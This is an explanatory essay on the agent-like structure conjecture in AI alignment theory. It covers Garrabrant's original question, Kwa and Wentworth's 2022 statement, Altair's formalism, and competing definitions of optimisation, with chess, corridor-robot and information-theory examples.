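# Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure? The conjecture's formal statements and the attempts to prove it

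## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

The agent-like structure conjecture is the unproved claim that a system that reliably brings about particular outcomes across many environments probably contains a world model, a search process and a represented objective, all working together. The world model predicts how the environment responds to actions, the search process looks for a plan that reaches a goal, and the represented objective encodes the outcomes the system pursues. The question comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Training selects AI systems for how well they perform, but much of the worry about advanced AI concerns what happens inside them.

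Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), introduces the conjecture in *Agent structure problem* and calls it "pre-formal" because its terms still lack exact definitions. The group thinks either answer would be useful. If the conjecture is mostly true, observing a system from outside puts a bound on how agentic it is. If it is false, some systems perform well across a wide range of environments without being agents internally, and Dovetail expects those systems to be less dangerous.

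### Behaviour and structure

Suppose two chess programs play only one ending, as White, with a king and rook against Black's lone king. The search program works out every move afresh. It examines its legal moves, Black's replies, its own answers to those, and so on down to checkmate, then plays the move that forces mate soonest against the best defence. Mate never takes more than sixteen moves. The table program looks up the position in a list that holds one move for each position. Three pieces can stand on 64 squares in fewer than 250,000 ways, so the list fits in less than a megabyte. If a programmer fills the list by running the search program on every position, the two programs play identical moves in every game. The table program might reply faster, but a short delay before each move would remove that difference.

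Their insides are quite different. The search program contains the rules for how the pieces move and a test for checkmate. If the programmer changes a few lines to replace that test with one for stalemate, the program starts playing for stalemate from every position. The table contains no such test, so making it play for stalemate would mean rewriting most of its entries.

A policy is the rule that turns what a system has observed so far into its next action, however that rule is implemented. The two programs implement the same policy. A behavioural property, such as winning every rook ending within sixteen moves, depends only on the policy's inputs and outputs. A structural property, such as containing a test for checkmate, concerns how the system computes the policy, and two systems with identical behaviour can differ on it.

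This rules out the simplest version of the conjecture. The table program passes every test of play that the search program passes, so no premise about behaviour alone can guarantee that a system is searching internally. A proof needs a further assumption. It might limit the system's size (a table for the whole of chess would have far more entries than any computer could store), make the claim only probabilistic, or include facts about where the system came from.

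### The loop between agent and environment

Most theorems that bear on the conjecture use the same model of how an agent interacts with its environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, and the system receives an observation that may reveal all or only part of that state. The system's policy maps the history of observations and actions to a new action. The action, together with chance, changes the state, and the process repeats. In the rook ending, the state and the observation are both the position, the action is White's move, and the environment's response is Black's reply.

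The simplest formal version is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function that scores the results. Under the Markov assumption, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. For example, a robot might move left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered from the left, with a charging dock in cell 5. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Pushing against an end wall also leaves it in place. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the dock before a deadline and 0 otherwise. (Strictly, the state is then the cell together with the time left.) A process of this kind always has at least one best policy that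 needs no memory, because the current state contains all the information relevant to the future.

Suppose the lights are off and the robot has only one sensor, which reads "wall" in cells 1 and 5 and "open" in the other three. This is partial observability: the observations do not reveal the full state. A reading of "wall" could mean that the robot is at the dock or at the opposite end of the corridor. The robot's past actions and observations can distinguish the two. If it read "open", tried to move right and then read "wall", it must be in cell 5, since a failed move would have left it in an open cell. A good policy in the dark corridor therefore has to retain some information from past observations.

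A policy's regret measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy, and in its simplest form is the best policy's expected reward minus its own. Suppose the robot, with the lights back on, starts in cell 1 with five steps to go. The best policy always moves right and needs at least four successes in five tries, which has a probability of about 0.92. A policy that pushes left on the first step and then moves right needs four successes in four tries, which has a probability of about 0.66. Its regret is about 0.26. The failure rate, written δ, is the regret divided by the best policy's expected reward, or about 0.29 here.

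The raw score alone would be misleading. With a deadline of four steps, the best policy succeeds only 66% of the time, so a 66% success rate, which was poor under the longer deadline, now means zero regret. Under partial observability, the fair comparison is with the best policy that receives the same observations, since otherwise every policy would look bad for lacking information that none could have had. In either case, regret is a property of behaviour. The two chess programs have exactly the same regret, and a theorem that starts from low regret has to derive a claim about structure from it.

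### Garrabrant's question

The idea has older precedents, as Dovetail acknowledges, but within agent foundations the discussion goes back to a short post by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, dated 23 August 2019. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, where "architecture" means roughly what "structure" means above. His post is the earliest of the eight indexed on the *Agent-Structure Problem* page of LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared.

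He said at once that the question was badly specified, since he did not know what either phrase should mean. He asked instead whether anyone could define the terms so that the statement is true, useful and faithful to the spirit of the original. He mostly thought the answer was no, but he still wanted people to try, partly because a true version would be very useful and the attempt might show what the two phrases ought to mean.

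Garrabrant's tentative definition of agent-like architecture is close to the one later writers adopted. The system has a world model and a goal, and it searches over its possible outputs for one that, according to the model, leads to the goal. The search program in the rook ending fits this well, since its model is the rules of movement, its goal is checkmate, and it searches over moves. Garrabrant suggested that a world model might be anything with high "logical mutual information" with the environment. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the word "logical" extends it to matters that a computation settles, such as the factors of a large number before anyone has worked them out. He expected trouble in defining search broadly enough to cover everything that deserves the name. He was also open to an entirely different definition of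 agent-like architecture if that made the theorem true.

The table program looks like an immediate counterexample, but Garrabrant answered that perhaps the only way to get a table that behaves like an agent is to use something with agent-like architecture to find it. The programmer filled the chess table, for example, by running a search. A program could instead print every possible table for the rook ending without searching for good moves, and one of those tables would play perfectly. But the number of tables has more than a hundred thousand digits, and finding the right one again takes a search. So Garrabrant extended the conjecture to cover this case. If you see a program that behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to your attention.

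Garrabrant compared the result he wanted to the claim that correlation implies causation. Two things may be correlated because one causes the other, because they share a cause, or because someone selected the cases in which they match. The longer version of his conjecture similarly allows the agent-like architecture to be inside the program, upstream of it, or in the selection process.

One commenter tested this with the Sphex wasp, known for repeating the same routine in response to the same stimulus, however often an experimenter interferes. The commenter argued that either the wasp is not an agent, or it is part of a larger agent whose search took place over generations of ancestral wasps in their environment. Garrabrant said that he wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution. He added that agency might come in degrees, and that evolution alone might not get much beyond wasp-like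 behaviour unless it produced something that itself searches.

### Rice's theorem

Garrabrant also saw a possible conflict with a theorem in the theory of computation that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can take the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the program has a given property. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack.

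The chess example illustrates the proof. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it plays the rook ending perfectly. For any program X, we can write a new program that runs X, discards its output, and then plays the ending perfectly. The new program plays perfectly if X eventually stops, and never makes a move if X runs for ever. Applying the checker to the new program would therefore determine whether X stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

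Garrabrant asked, in effect, for a class of architectures that one could specify either by what the programs do or by their text. A mechanical test on the text that matched a behavioural class exactly would be the checker that Rice proved impossible. The two chess programs show a simpler form of the same problem. Any class defined only by how programs play must include the table program if it includes the search program, so the matching description of the text has to cover both.

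He thought that making the statement probabilistic and including the program's whole causal history might give it a chance. He did not explain why, but the reasons are fairly easy to supply. Rice's theorem is about procedures that must be right for every program, including contrived ones like the program that runs X first. A claim about what is probably true of programs that arise in some ordinary way can treat these as exceptions. The causal history also provides evidence that the program's text does not contain. The finished chess table has no search in it, but the record of how the programmer made it does. These reasons show only that Rice's theorem does not refute the probabilistic version, not that the probabilistic version is true.

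### How the claim becomes empty or false

Another reply tried to state the conjecture explicitly. It defined agent-like behaviour as actions that are more likely than chance to produce a consequence one could have specified in advance. A star reliably shines, but it fails the last condition because someone who names shining as its goal has chosen that goal after seeing what the star does. Bacteria do count, since anyone could have predicted that they would act in ways that help them reproduce.

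The reply then listed four ingredients that such behaviour requires:

- information about the world, or at least about the nearby part of it;
- information about how one's own actions affect that world;
- some means of using this information to choose actions that make the consequence likelier;
- a tendency to carry those actions out.

A system can get the information from its design, from experience or from reasoning about its inputs. Its way of choosing can also be built in. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line, then tumbles to a random new heading, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. It drifts towards food without computing a plan, because this response evolved as part of its chemistry.

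The author conceded that the result was nearly trivial and that each step in making it more precise brought it closer to "X = X". He was also sceptical of the word "architecture", which usually suggests deliberately designed parts. Some of the four ingredients could arise in a machine-learning system as side effects of training, and it is hard to say what a bacterium's architecture would be.

Garrabrant saw that his own question could become trivial. If agent-like behaviour is defined as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the conjecture is true by definition. It also becomes nearly trivial if the structural terms are too broad. If "world model" covers anything that carries information about the environment, and "search" covers any process that yields information about outcomes, the implication is almost guaranteed, because nothing can hit a specific target better than chance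 without information about it. The person who made this point in the discussion of the wasp thought the implication could be guaranteed probabilistically. Garrabrant asked whether it could be made to feel more like a formal proof.

Tighter definitions have counterexamples. If agent-like architecture means separate, identifiable parts for model, goal and planning inside the running system, then the chess table refutes the conjecture, and so does a more ordinary case. Q-learning, a standard method of training by trial and error, learns a score for each action in each state. In the basic form of the method, the trained system is a table of these scores, and it takes the highest-scoring action in each state. A defender of the conjecture might look to the training process instead and accept its learning algorithm as agent-like. That reply is harder to make for an ant colony, which forages and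 protects its nest with no plan held anywhere in it. The process that produced the colony is natural selection, which has no world model in the narrow sense and represents no goal. Counting natural selection as agent-like architecture anyway brings the conjecture close to the empty version.

Another reply suggested that every short proof that a system behaves like an agent will point out its agent-like architecture. The chess programs make this attractive. A proof that the search program wins can appeal to the search, but someone who has only the table must check its entries position by position or appeal to how the programmer filled it in. However, the suggestion was one sentence long and did not define "short" or "points out".

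Any version of the conjecture that has a chance of being true needs the word "probably", because a lookup table filled in at random could play perfectly by luck. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) restates Garrabrant's question in a form that allows for such accidents. It filters a class of systems for agent-like behaviour and asks whether those that pass have agent-like structure. The lucky table passes the filter, so the claim has to be that such tables are rare among the systems that pass, and how rare they are depends on which systems were in the original class.

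## Two attempts to write the conjecture down

Altair filters systems by their behaviour and then asks what is inside those that pass. This method comes from a research programme that John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out in *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021). In 2022 Wentworth and Thomas Kwa, another LessWrong contributor, stated the conjecture in a form that people could try to prove, and in 2024 Altair rewrote much of that statement in symbols.

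### Selection theorems

Wentworth began by asking for the "type signature" of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature specifies the types of its inputs and output, but not the rule that connects them. Wentworth wanted to know what kind of thing a goal is, what data structure could represent one, and what it takes as input. Existing theories disagree about the inputs. In the standard theorems about rational betting, a utility function scores the outcomes of predefined bets. In AI research, it often scores states of the world or sequences of states. Human goals seem to concern quantities inside a person's own model of the world, such as a friend's happiness, which nobody observes directly.

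A selection theorem is a result about which type signatures a selection process favours across a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning model, or competition for profit. A complete description of an agent's type signature would cover its parts, how they connect with one another and with the world, and how they are implemented in a low-level system such as a brain or a network's weights. Altair later treated Garrabrant's question about behaviour and architecture as a call for a selection theorem.

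The best-known examples are the coherence theorems. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap to the fruit they prefer. A trader can take them through the three swaps again and again, collecting three pennies each time. The coherence theorems show that an agent chooses as though it were maximising expected utility if its strategy is not dominated, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. This becomes a claim about selection if we add the premise that evolution or training weeds out systems that waste resources. Wentworth fits several known results into this form in a follow-up, *Some existing selection theorems*, and notes that the added premise is usually left implicit.

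Wentworth does not think the coherence theorems are good enough as they stand. On episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, in 2022, he gave the example of a financial market. Nobody can reliably extract money from an ideal market, so the theorems seem to imply that the market has a utility function, but it need not have one. Suppose the traders together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. They might then be willing to swap the shares one for one, or only at two for one, depending on which trades they made on the way. Those trades moved wealth towards people who favour one company or the other. The theorems assume, without stating it, that preferences do not depend on the path taken to the current holdings. When a real system breaks a theorem about ideal agents in this way, Wentworth takes it as a reason to revise the theorem.

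In the same interview, Wentworth used modularity to explain the problem with building a selection theorem on the wrong concept. Organisms are very modular, and neural networks seem to be too, which suggests that selection tends to produce modules. But Wentworth thinks nobody yet has the right definition of modularity. A theorem built on a poor definition would have to assume a lot and would prove little, because the definition would exclude some modular systems and include others that are not modular in any important way. Theorems about "world models" and "search" could fail in the same way. Wentworth also called "selection theorems" a bad name, but others have adopted it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), a conference paper on the internal structure that competent agents need, uses the term.

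### The 2022 statement and its bounty

Kwa described the ultimate goal of a sequence of posts that Wentworth was then writing as a selection theorem. Wentworth (2022) reproduces the statement in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. The theorem would show that if a system steers "far-away" parts of the world into a small chunk of their state space (the set of states they could be in), then it is very likely "consequentialist, in that it has an internal world-model and search process". Kwa explained "very likely" as "probability approaching 1 with increasing model size / optimization power / whatever", and added that the conclusion is about structure, not behaviour.

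Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who stated the theorem precisely and fully proved it before Wentworth did. A disproof would also qualify if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement, and partial contributions would earn a proportional share. The prize was to shrink to zero over roughly the next twelve months and as Wentworth finished the sequence, so it should have expired around mid-2023. Nobody appears to have earned the full prize, since Altair wrote in April 2024 that there was still no theorem, nor even a conjecture in the mathematical sense. It is unclear whether Kwa paid anything for partial progress.

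The phrases "far-away" and "small chunk" have fairly specific meanings. Wentworth pictures the world as a probabilistic graphical model, a network of variables whose links mark direct influence, and singles out one part of it as the system. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of the network from the rest, so that once you know the values in the blanket, looking inside it tells you nothing more about the outside. Far-away variables lie beyond many nested blankets. If someone in London posts a book to a friend in Sydney, the sender's influence on the book has to pass through the sorting office, then the aircraft, then the delivery van. The friend's doorstep is a very small chunk of the book's state space, since the book could have ended up almost anywhere.

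Kwa's wording did not say that the steering must be robust. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the post, sketched a reason to expect the conjecture to be true. Controlling a distant point means controlling the causal path to it and cancelling whatever the rest of the world does to it, and both require predicting the world's effects. A system with limited memory and computing power will also meet disturbances it has never seen before, so it needs some general way to turn its predictions into solutions. This reasoning fails if nothing interferes, because a system sealed off with its target could manage with a few simple rules. Ruthenis therefore proposed that the system must *robustly* steer far-away parts of the world. Wentworth replied that he was so used to assuming robustness that he had not noticed its absence, and he added the word to the post. However, Ruthenis counts any internal process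 that does the predicting as a world model "by definition", which again risks making the conjecture true but empty.

The probability in the conclusion is harder to repair. Wentworth says its main purpose is to allow compression arguments, in which a system too small to store a separate answer for every situation has to use a general method. He does not specify which systems the probability ranges over, and this mattered in an exchange between two other commenters, Alex Flint and Eigil Rischel. Flint described a computer that waits a day and then takes over other machines with an attack that its owner has scripted. Rischel answered that almost no initial state of a computer contains such a script. He argued that the script becomes likely only if the system includes the programmer, who does have a world model. Flint replied that almost no arrangement of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen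 atoms contains a programmer either, and that the script is much simpler than a human being, so it is more likely to form by chance. Flint's reply is convincing if systems are drawn at random from all physical arrangements. A useful version of the conjecture would have to draw them from a more realistic source, such as a training process.

Kwa's conclusion also leaves out the represented objective. Wentworth treats the objective as an input to the search process, probably one that refers to parts of the world model. Later writers tend to list it separately. *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, a 2025 post on a theorem from control theory, describes agent-like structure as a world model and a search process "along with some kind of value representation".

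### What would count as a solution

Wentworth tried to state the problem clearly enough that he would be willing, in principle, to judge entries for a prize, and much of his post describes ways to solve the wrong problem. Proving behavioural equivalence does not count as a solution. His examples of such proofs are the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem from control theory. A coherence theorem applies equally to the two chess programs from the rook ending, so it cannot show what either contains. Wentworth wants a conclusion about subsystems that exchange only certain kinds of information with everything else, such as a search process that receives a goal and returns a plan.

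He also rules out mathematical frameworks that are too weak to represent the everyday world. A proof that assumes a Markov decision process with no hidden state "would not cut it", and neither would one that assumes a state machine with fewer than exponentially many states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. A device with 300 on-off switches has 2^300 states, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The framework must also describe neural networks and living things without an exponential blow-up, although it can ignore quantum mechanics. The corridor robot example fails this test. With the lights on, the robot sees its full state, and with the lights off, it has hidden state but still only five cells. By Wentworth's standard, a theorem about fully observed worlds is at most a step towards the result.

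A disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof. Either one has to choose a framework and make the vague parts of the claim precise. A proof needs only one framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to cover every such framework, because the claim might still be true when made precise in another way. Wentworth expected many people to model the system and its environment as arbitrary programs, invoke Rice's theorem and declare the conjecture false. This would not persuade him, because neither real agents nor real environments are arbitrary programs. He compares it to "proving" that learning is impossible because some very general class of functions takes exponentially many data points to learn. The real world has a causal structure in space and time, information spreads at a finite speed, and physical laws are symmetric in space and time. A disproof has to work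 even in environments with features like these. Such a general result is possible in principle. Gödel proved his incompleteness theorem for one system of arithmetic, and the proof carries over to any other that is expressive enough.

This asymmetry is reasonable for a claim with so many undefined terms, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Flint asked whether one physical system that steers distant things without a world model or planning would be enough. Wentworth said it could be, though he would not be surprised to look at such a case and decide that the problem description had left something out. He also allowed people attempting a proof to add conditions, with a judge deciding whether they are too restrictive. Under these rules, a counterexample may lead only to a revised premise, as happened with the missing word "robustly". A counterexample to a formal statement would at least refute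 that statement.

### Altair's formalism

Altair led a team of six on the problem at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, in early 2024. The project was too short to find and prove a theorem, so the team worked on narrower questions, such as what "structure" or "modular" could mean mathematically and what it takes for one thing to be a model of another. Altair then described a formalism that gives each object a name and a type signature but deliberately leaves most of the definitions for later.

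He starts with two dynamical systems, a policy and an environment, that feed into each other. The environment has a set of states S, and the policy has a set of memory states M. Each sends the other one bit per time step. Four functions run the loop:

- obs(s) turns an environment state into an observation;
- Φ_π(m, o) updates the policy's memory m when it receives observation o;
- act(m) turns a memory state into an action;
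- Φ_env(s, a) updates the environment's state s when it receives action a.

One full cycle, starting from environment state s and memory m, gives

s_next = Φ_env(s, act(Φ_π(m, obs(s)))).

In a version of the dark corridor where moves never fail, S is the set of five cells, and obs returns 1 for "wall" in cells 1 and 5 and 0 for "open" elsewhere. In cell 4, a policy that always moves right receives 0, stores "open" in its memory and outputs "right", and Φ_env moves it to cell 5. There it receives 1, and because its memory holds "open", it can change the memory to "at the dock". Performance depends on the cell, but the policy receives only the bit, so Altair has to keep obs separate from Φ_env.

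The equations treat the policy and the environment alike, so nothing in them marks the policy as the agent. The asymmetry comes only from Altair scoring states of the environment and not states of the policy's memory. The policy is also separate from its environment, which can affect it only through the observation bit and so can never damage or rewrite it. Real agents are part of the world they act on, but Altair accepts the simplification because theories of such "embedded" agents are substantially harder.

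He next defines an environment class, ENV, which contains the possible worlds in which the policy might run. They all share the same set S so that he can compare performance across them. The class has to be diverse. If it contained only mazes without loops, and performance meant eventually reaching the exit, the rule "stay against the left wall" would always succeed, though nobody would call it an agent. The policy class, POL, should include lookup tables, exact and approximate utility maximisers, and algorithms like those inside trained networks, including some that nobody yet understands. Running every policy in every environment produces a collection of trajectories through S. The function perf(π, t) gives a single number for how well policy π has done across all the environments by time t.

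Altair does not define perf, but he requires that if every state one policy reaches is worse than every state another reaches, the first policy scores lower. He thinks expected utility is the natural choice, perhaps with more weight on simpler environments. Using it would not assume that high-scoring policies have agent-like structure, because a policy could score well on a utility function without maximising it, or while pursuing a different but similar function.

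The filter keeps the policies that reach a performance threshold r:

POL(t, r) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r}.

Lookup tables can pass this filter, so Altair adds a limit n on description length:

POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, and the number of sequences roughly doubles with each time step. A shorter policy that behaves the same way has to exploit some regularity in the table, and Altair hopes that this regularity is agent structure. He expects structure to increase as t and r increase and n decreases.

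Pushing the numbers that way creates two problems. First, if n is too small, no policy performs well, since "there's only so much you can do in a ten-line python program". Altair therefore requires n to be at least the length of π_agent, a policy that really is an agent, "whatever we mean by that". Second, only finitely many performances are possible by a fixed time t. Altair counts 2^t, the number of action sequences, which is right for a single environment. Across a class of environments, performance depends on how the policy responds to each observation history. There are 2^(t+1) − 2 histories of up to t bits, and a policy answers each with one bit, so there are 2^(2^(t+1) − 2) possible behaviours, or 16,384 for t = 3. The number grows quickly with t but is always finite, so raising r without limit eventually empties the filtered set. To avoid this, Altair replaces r with δ and keeps the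 policies that fall short of ideal performance by at most δ.

### The limit he hopes for

The last object is struct(π), a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1. An ideal agent scores 1, a lookup table perhaps 0, and most policies close to 0. Altair wants a function ε(t, δ, n) such that every policy π in POL(t, δ, n) satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

Given the number of parameters in a model, how long it ran and how well it did, this would yield the least agent structure it could have. Setting ε to 1 everywhere makes the inequality true and useless. Altair hopes that, for every n, ε tends to 0 as t grows without limit and δ shrinks to 0. (He writes δ → ∞, but an unlimited shortfall would let every policy through, so he must mean 0.)

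In case this fails, he suggests two limits in a single variable, and both have problems. The first holds t and n fixed and requires ever better performance. This version has to hold for every n, including an n large enough for a complete table of the best actions up to time t. A policy that reads its actions from such a table has no shortfall and no agent structure. The second holds δ and n fixed and lets t grow. If performance is a score between 0 and 1, δ = 1 admits every policy however long the run. This version could hold only if performance accumulates over time, so that a fixed shortfall becomes a stricter requirement as t grows.

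The joint limit avoids both objections, because for any fixed n the run eventually outlasts every complete table that fits. A gigabyte of one-bit entries covers only 31 steps. But the limit requires struct to be exactly 1 for any policy whose shortfall tends to 0, since such a policy passes the filter for any δ above 0 once t is large enough. If performance is an average over time, this includes a policy that reads its first thousand actions from a list and plans all the rest, because the list doesn't lower its performance in the long run. The limit also gives no information about policies that always fall slightly short of the ideal, which presumably include all real systems. For these, the useful part of the result would be how fast ε falls, and Altair makes no proposal about that.

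The result would in any case be only a lower bound. Altair told a commenter that an agent hidden inside a policy would go undetected if it did not affect performance during the measured interval.

Altair is clear that none of this is yet a conjecture, because his limit is neither true nor false until someone defines perf, len, struct and the two classes. Even the length limit depends on a definition of an agent, through π_agent. He also leaves other choices open. Time could be continuous, and the dynamics could involve chance. One could rule out lookup tables by enlarging the environment class instead of limiting length, since a finite table has no rows for situations outside the class it was written for. Wentworth's "far-away" condition could be expressed as a performance measure that moves to ever more distant parts of the environment.

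Altair also lists four other forms that a theorem might take:

- Policies that do better than average have some positive amount of agent-like structure.
- The only policy with optimal performance is the one with agent structure.
- Agent structure is formally undecidable.
- Policies that perform well end up containing a model of the particular environment they are in.

The claim about a unique optimal policy cannot be right as stated, because the table program and the search program both play the rook ending perfectly. It would need at least a limit on program length. Undecidability would mean that no general procedure could determine whether a policy has agent structure, but such structure might still be common among policies that perform well. The claim about models leaves out search and objectives, so it is the weakest claim about structure and probably the easiest to prove.

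| | Kwa and Wentworth | Altair |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small part of their state space | By time t, the policy's shortfall from ideal performance across the environment class is at most δ |
| Quantifier | The system is "very likely" to have the structure, with no stated distribution over systems | Every policy that passes the filter |
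| Size condition | Probability tends to 1 as model size or optimisation power increases | Description length at most n, where n is at least the length of a true agent |
| Conclusion | An internal world model and search process | Degree of agent structure at least 1 − ε, where ε tends to 0 as t grows and δ shrinks |
| Undefined terms | "Robustly", the probability, the queries that the search process puts to the world model | perf, len, struct, the policy and environment classes, π_agent |

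The quantifiers differ more than the informal versions suggest. Kwa and Wentworth allow rare exceptions, but Altair's inequality covers every policy that passes, so the length limit and the long run have to rule out every policy that would pass by luck.

Kwa expects more structure in larger models, while Altair expects more under a tighter limit on length. These conditions seem to conflict, but they are compatible if what matters is size relative to the number of situations the system has to handle. A larger model has room for a world model and a search process, but also for a longer lookup table. Greater size favours structure only if the variety of situations grows faster than the space to store answers to them.

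## Robust goal achievement: what the system must do

Both statements of the conjecture leave open what a system must do to count as behaving like an agent. A loose premise would admit bombs and viruses, which nobody expects to contain a planner, while a very strict one might admit nothing. LessWrong writers usually call steering the world into a narrow set of outcomes "optimisation", but they don't agree on a definition. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail lists finding a definition among its core research problems.

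The conjecture's premise has to describe what happens to the world without mentioning what is inside the system. *Optimization*, a LessWrong reference page last edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky in May 2026, describes an optimisation process as one that reaches otherwise improbable states by searching for actions predicted to lead there. This definition can't serve as the premise, because including search would make half of the conjecture true by definition.

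### Convergence despite disturbance

*The ground of optimization*, by Alex Flint, defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from any configuration in a large set, called the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball released anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, even if someone knocks it off course. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because a nudge to one of them changes where they come to rest.

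A bottle cap doesn't qualify either. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, had raised it as a problem for other definitions because a cap keeps water in a small region. Flint answers that the water started inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that escapes has no tendency to return.

Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball rolling to the bottom of a slope recovers if you move it, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, with the robot making the whole system more robust. The robot is also a distinct part that steers, and many optimising systems have no such part. A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and Flint argues that it would recover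 even if someone cut it off at the base. But the tree is not divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Its DNA is not a separate controller, because every cell has its own copy and a strand of DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell.

If Flint is right about trees, his definition is too weak to serve as the conjecture's premise, because a tree satisfies it without having a separate planner. The definition also doesn't specify how to count configurations when deciding whether a target is "small", which disturbances matter, or how long the system must keep going. And it describes a single physical system in a single setting, so the ball can satisfy it without having to detect which valley it is in.

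### Distance and description length

In *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), Wentworth adds the condition that the target must be far away. Without this condition, someone could draw a boundary around a rock, call everything that crosses the boundary an action, and claim that the rock is optimising its own actions, since it always does exactly what it does. Distance in time is enough, so a person planning next week's party can qualify, and so can a bacterium that keeps itself alive, because its target is its own future state.

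A possible objection is that any distant goal can be turned into a nearby one. If u scores the distant outcome X, then

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

scores the present action A by the average result of taking it, and a system that maximises u′ also maximises u. Wentworth agrees, but notes that the reverse need not hold. A score for the rock's present behaviour may not correspond to any goal about distant things. He had not yet proved that some systems optimise at a distance while others do not, and he told a commenter that the post doesn't deal with robustness. Distance therefore removes the rock but does nothing about viruses, which affect people a long way off.

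An earlier post, *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), offers a way to measure how far a system has steered the world. Wentworth starts with a reference model P₂, which assigns a probability to each state x of the world. The best code for that model uses −log₂ P₂(x) bits to describe x, so likely states have short descriptions. If the system's choices θ make the actual probabilities P₁(x; θ), the average description takes

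−Σ P₁(x; θ) log₂ P₂(x) bits, summed over all states x.

To optimise is to change θ so that this number falls, and Wentworth wants that to work from many different starting values of θ.

In the five-cell corridor, suppose the reference model gives the dock a probability of 1/2 and each of the other cells 1/8. The code uses 1 bit for the dock and 3 bits for any other cell. If the robot is equally likely to be anywhere, describing its position takes 2.6 bits on average. Once the robot reliably reaches the dock, this falls to 1 bit. Wentworth splits this average into the unpredictability of the outcome (its entropy) and the mismatch between the actual probabilities and the reference model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Here the entropy falls from 2.32 bits to 0, while the mismatch rises from 0.28 to 1 because the reference model gives the dock a probability of only 1/2.

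For any utility function u on a finite set of states, minimising this length is equivalent to maximising expected utility if we choose P₂(x) proportional to 2^(αu(x)), with α positive. This makes the definition very general, but the result depends on the choice of P₂. If someone chooses the reference model after seeing what the rock does, the rock will score perfectly. A bomb can also shorten the description of a town if the code gives rubble shorter strings than standing houses.

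### Scores across many environments

The ball and the rock are easier to exclude if the system has to succeed in many different worlds. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes this into a formula. For a policy π, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a class E.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within fixed limits. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with K(μ) = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with K(μ) = 20 has a weight of about a millionth.

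Simple environments therefore dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but performance in the others almost completely determines the score. The weights also depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, which acts as the programming language. Legg and Hutter found that natural choices made little difference to the ranking of some simple agents, but they accept that the ranking can change. An unnatural choice could badly distort the score. For example, if a one-bit program described a world that rewards only pressing the left button, an agent that always pressed left would earn at least half of the maximum score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) accordingly treats the score as relative to a particular machine.

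A more serious difficulty for the conjecture is that the environment sets the goal by issuing the rewards, so a high-scoring policy has to pursue whatever each world rewards. This excludes a bomb, since few simple worlds reward only an explosion. But it also penalises the search program from the rook ending, which would keep playing for checkmate in worlds that reward stalemate. The conjecture is about systems that bring about particular outcomes, and a capable system with a fixed goal of its own might score badly on this test.

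Altair keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. He would like to assume only an ordering of the environment's states from worse to better, without a numerical utility function or probabilities over environments, but he isn't sure when an ordering is enough. Suppose we rank the corridor's cells from 1 to 5 and test two policies in two environments. One policy ends up in cells 1 and 5, and the other ends up in cell 3 both times. The ordering doesn't determine which policy did better. If we score each cell by its number, they tie; if we square the numbers, the first policy wins; and if we take square roots, the second wins. Probabilities over environments raise a similar problem, since the environments in an infinite list cannot all have equal probability. Altair adds that an agent should be able to reasonably anticipate the probabilities.

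A regret bound corrects for how hard the task is, but stating one still requires choosing the goals and environments, and deciding whether the bound applies to each environment or only to the average. A system with an average failure rate of 1% over a hundred mazes can still fail every time in one of them.

### Bombs, viruses and evolution

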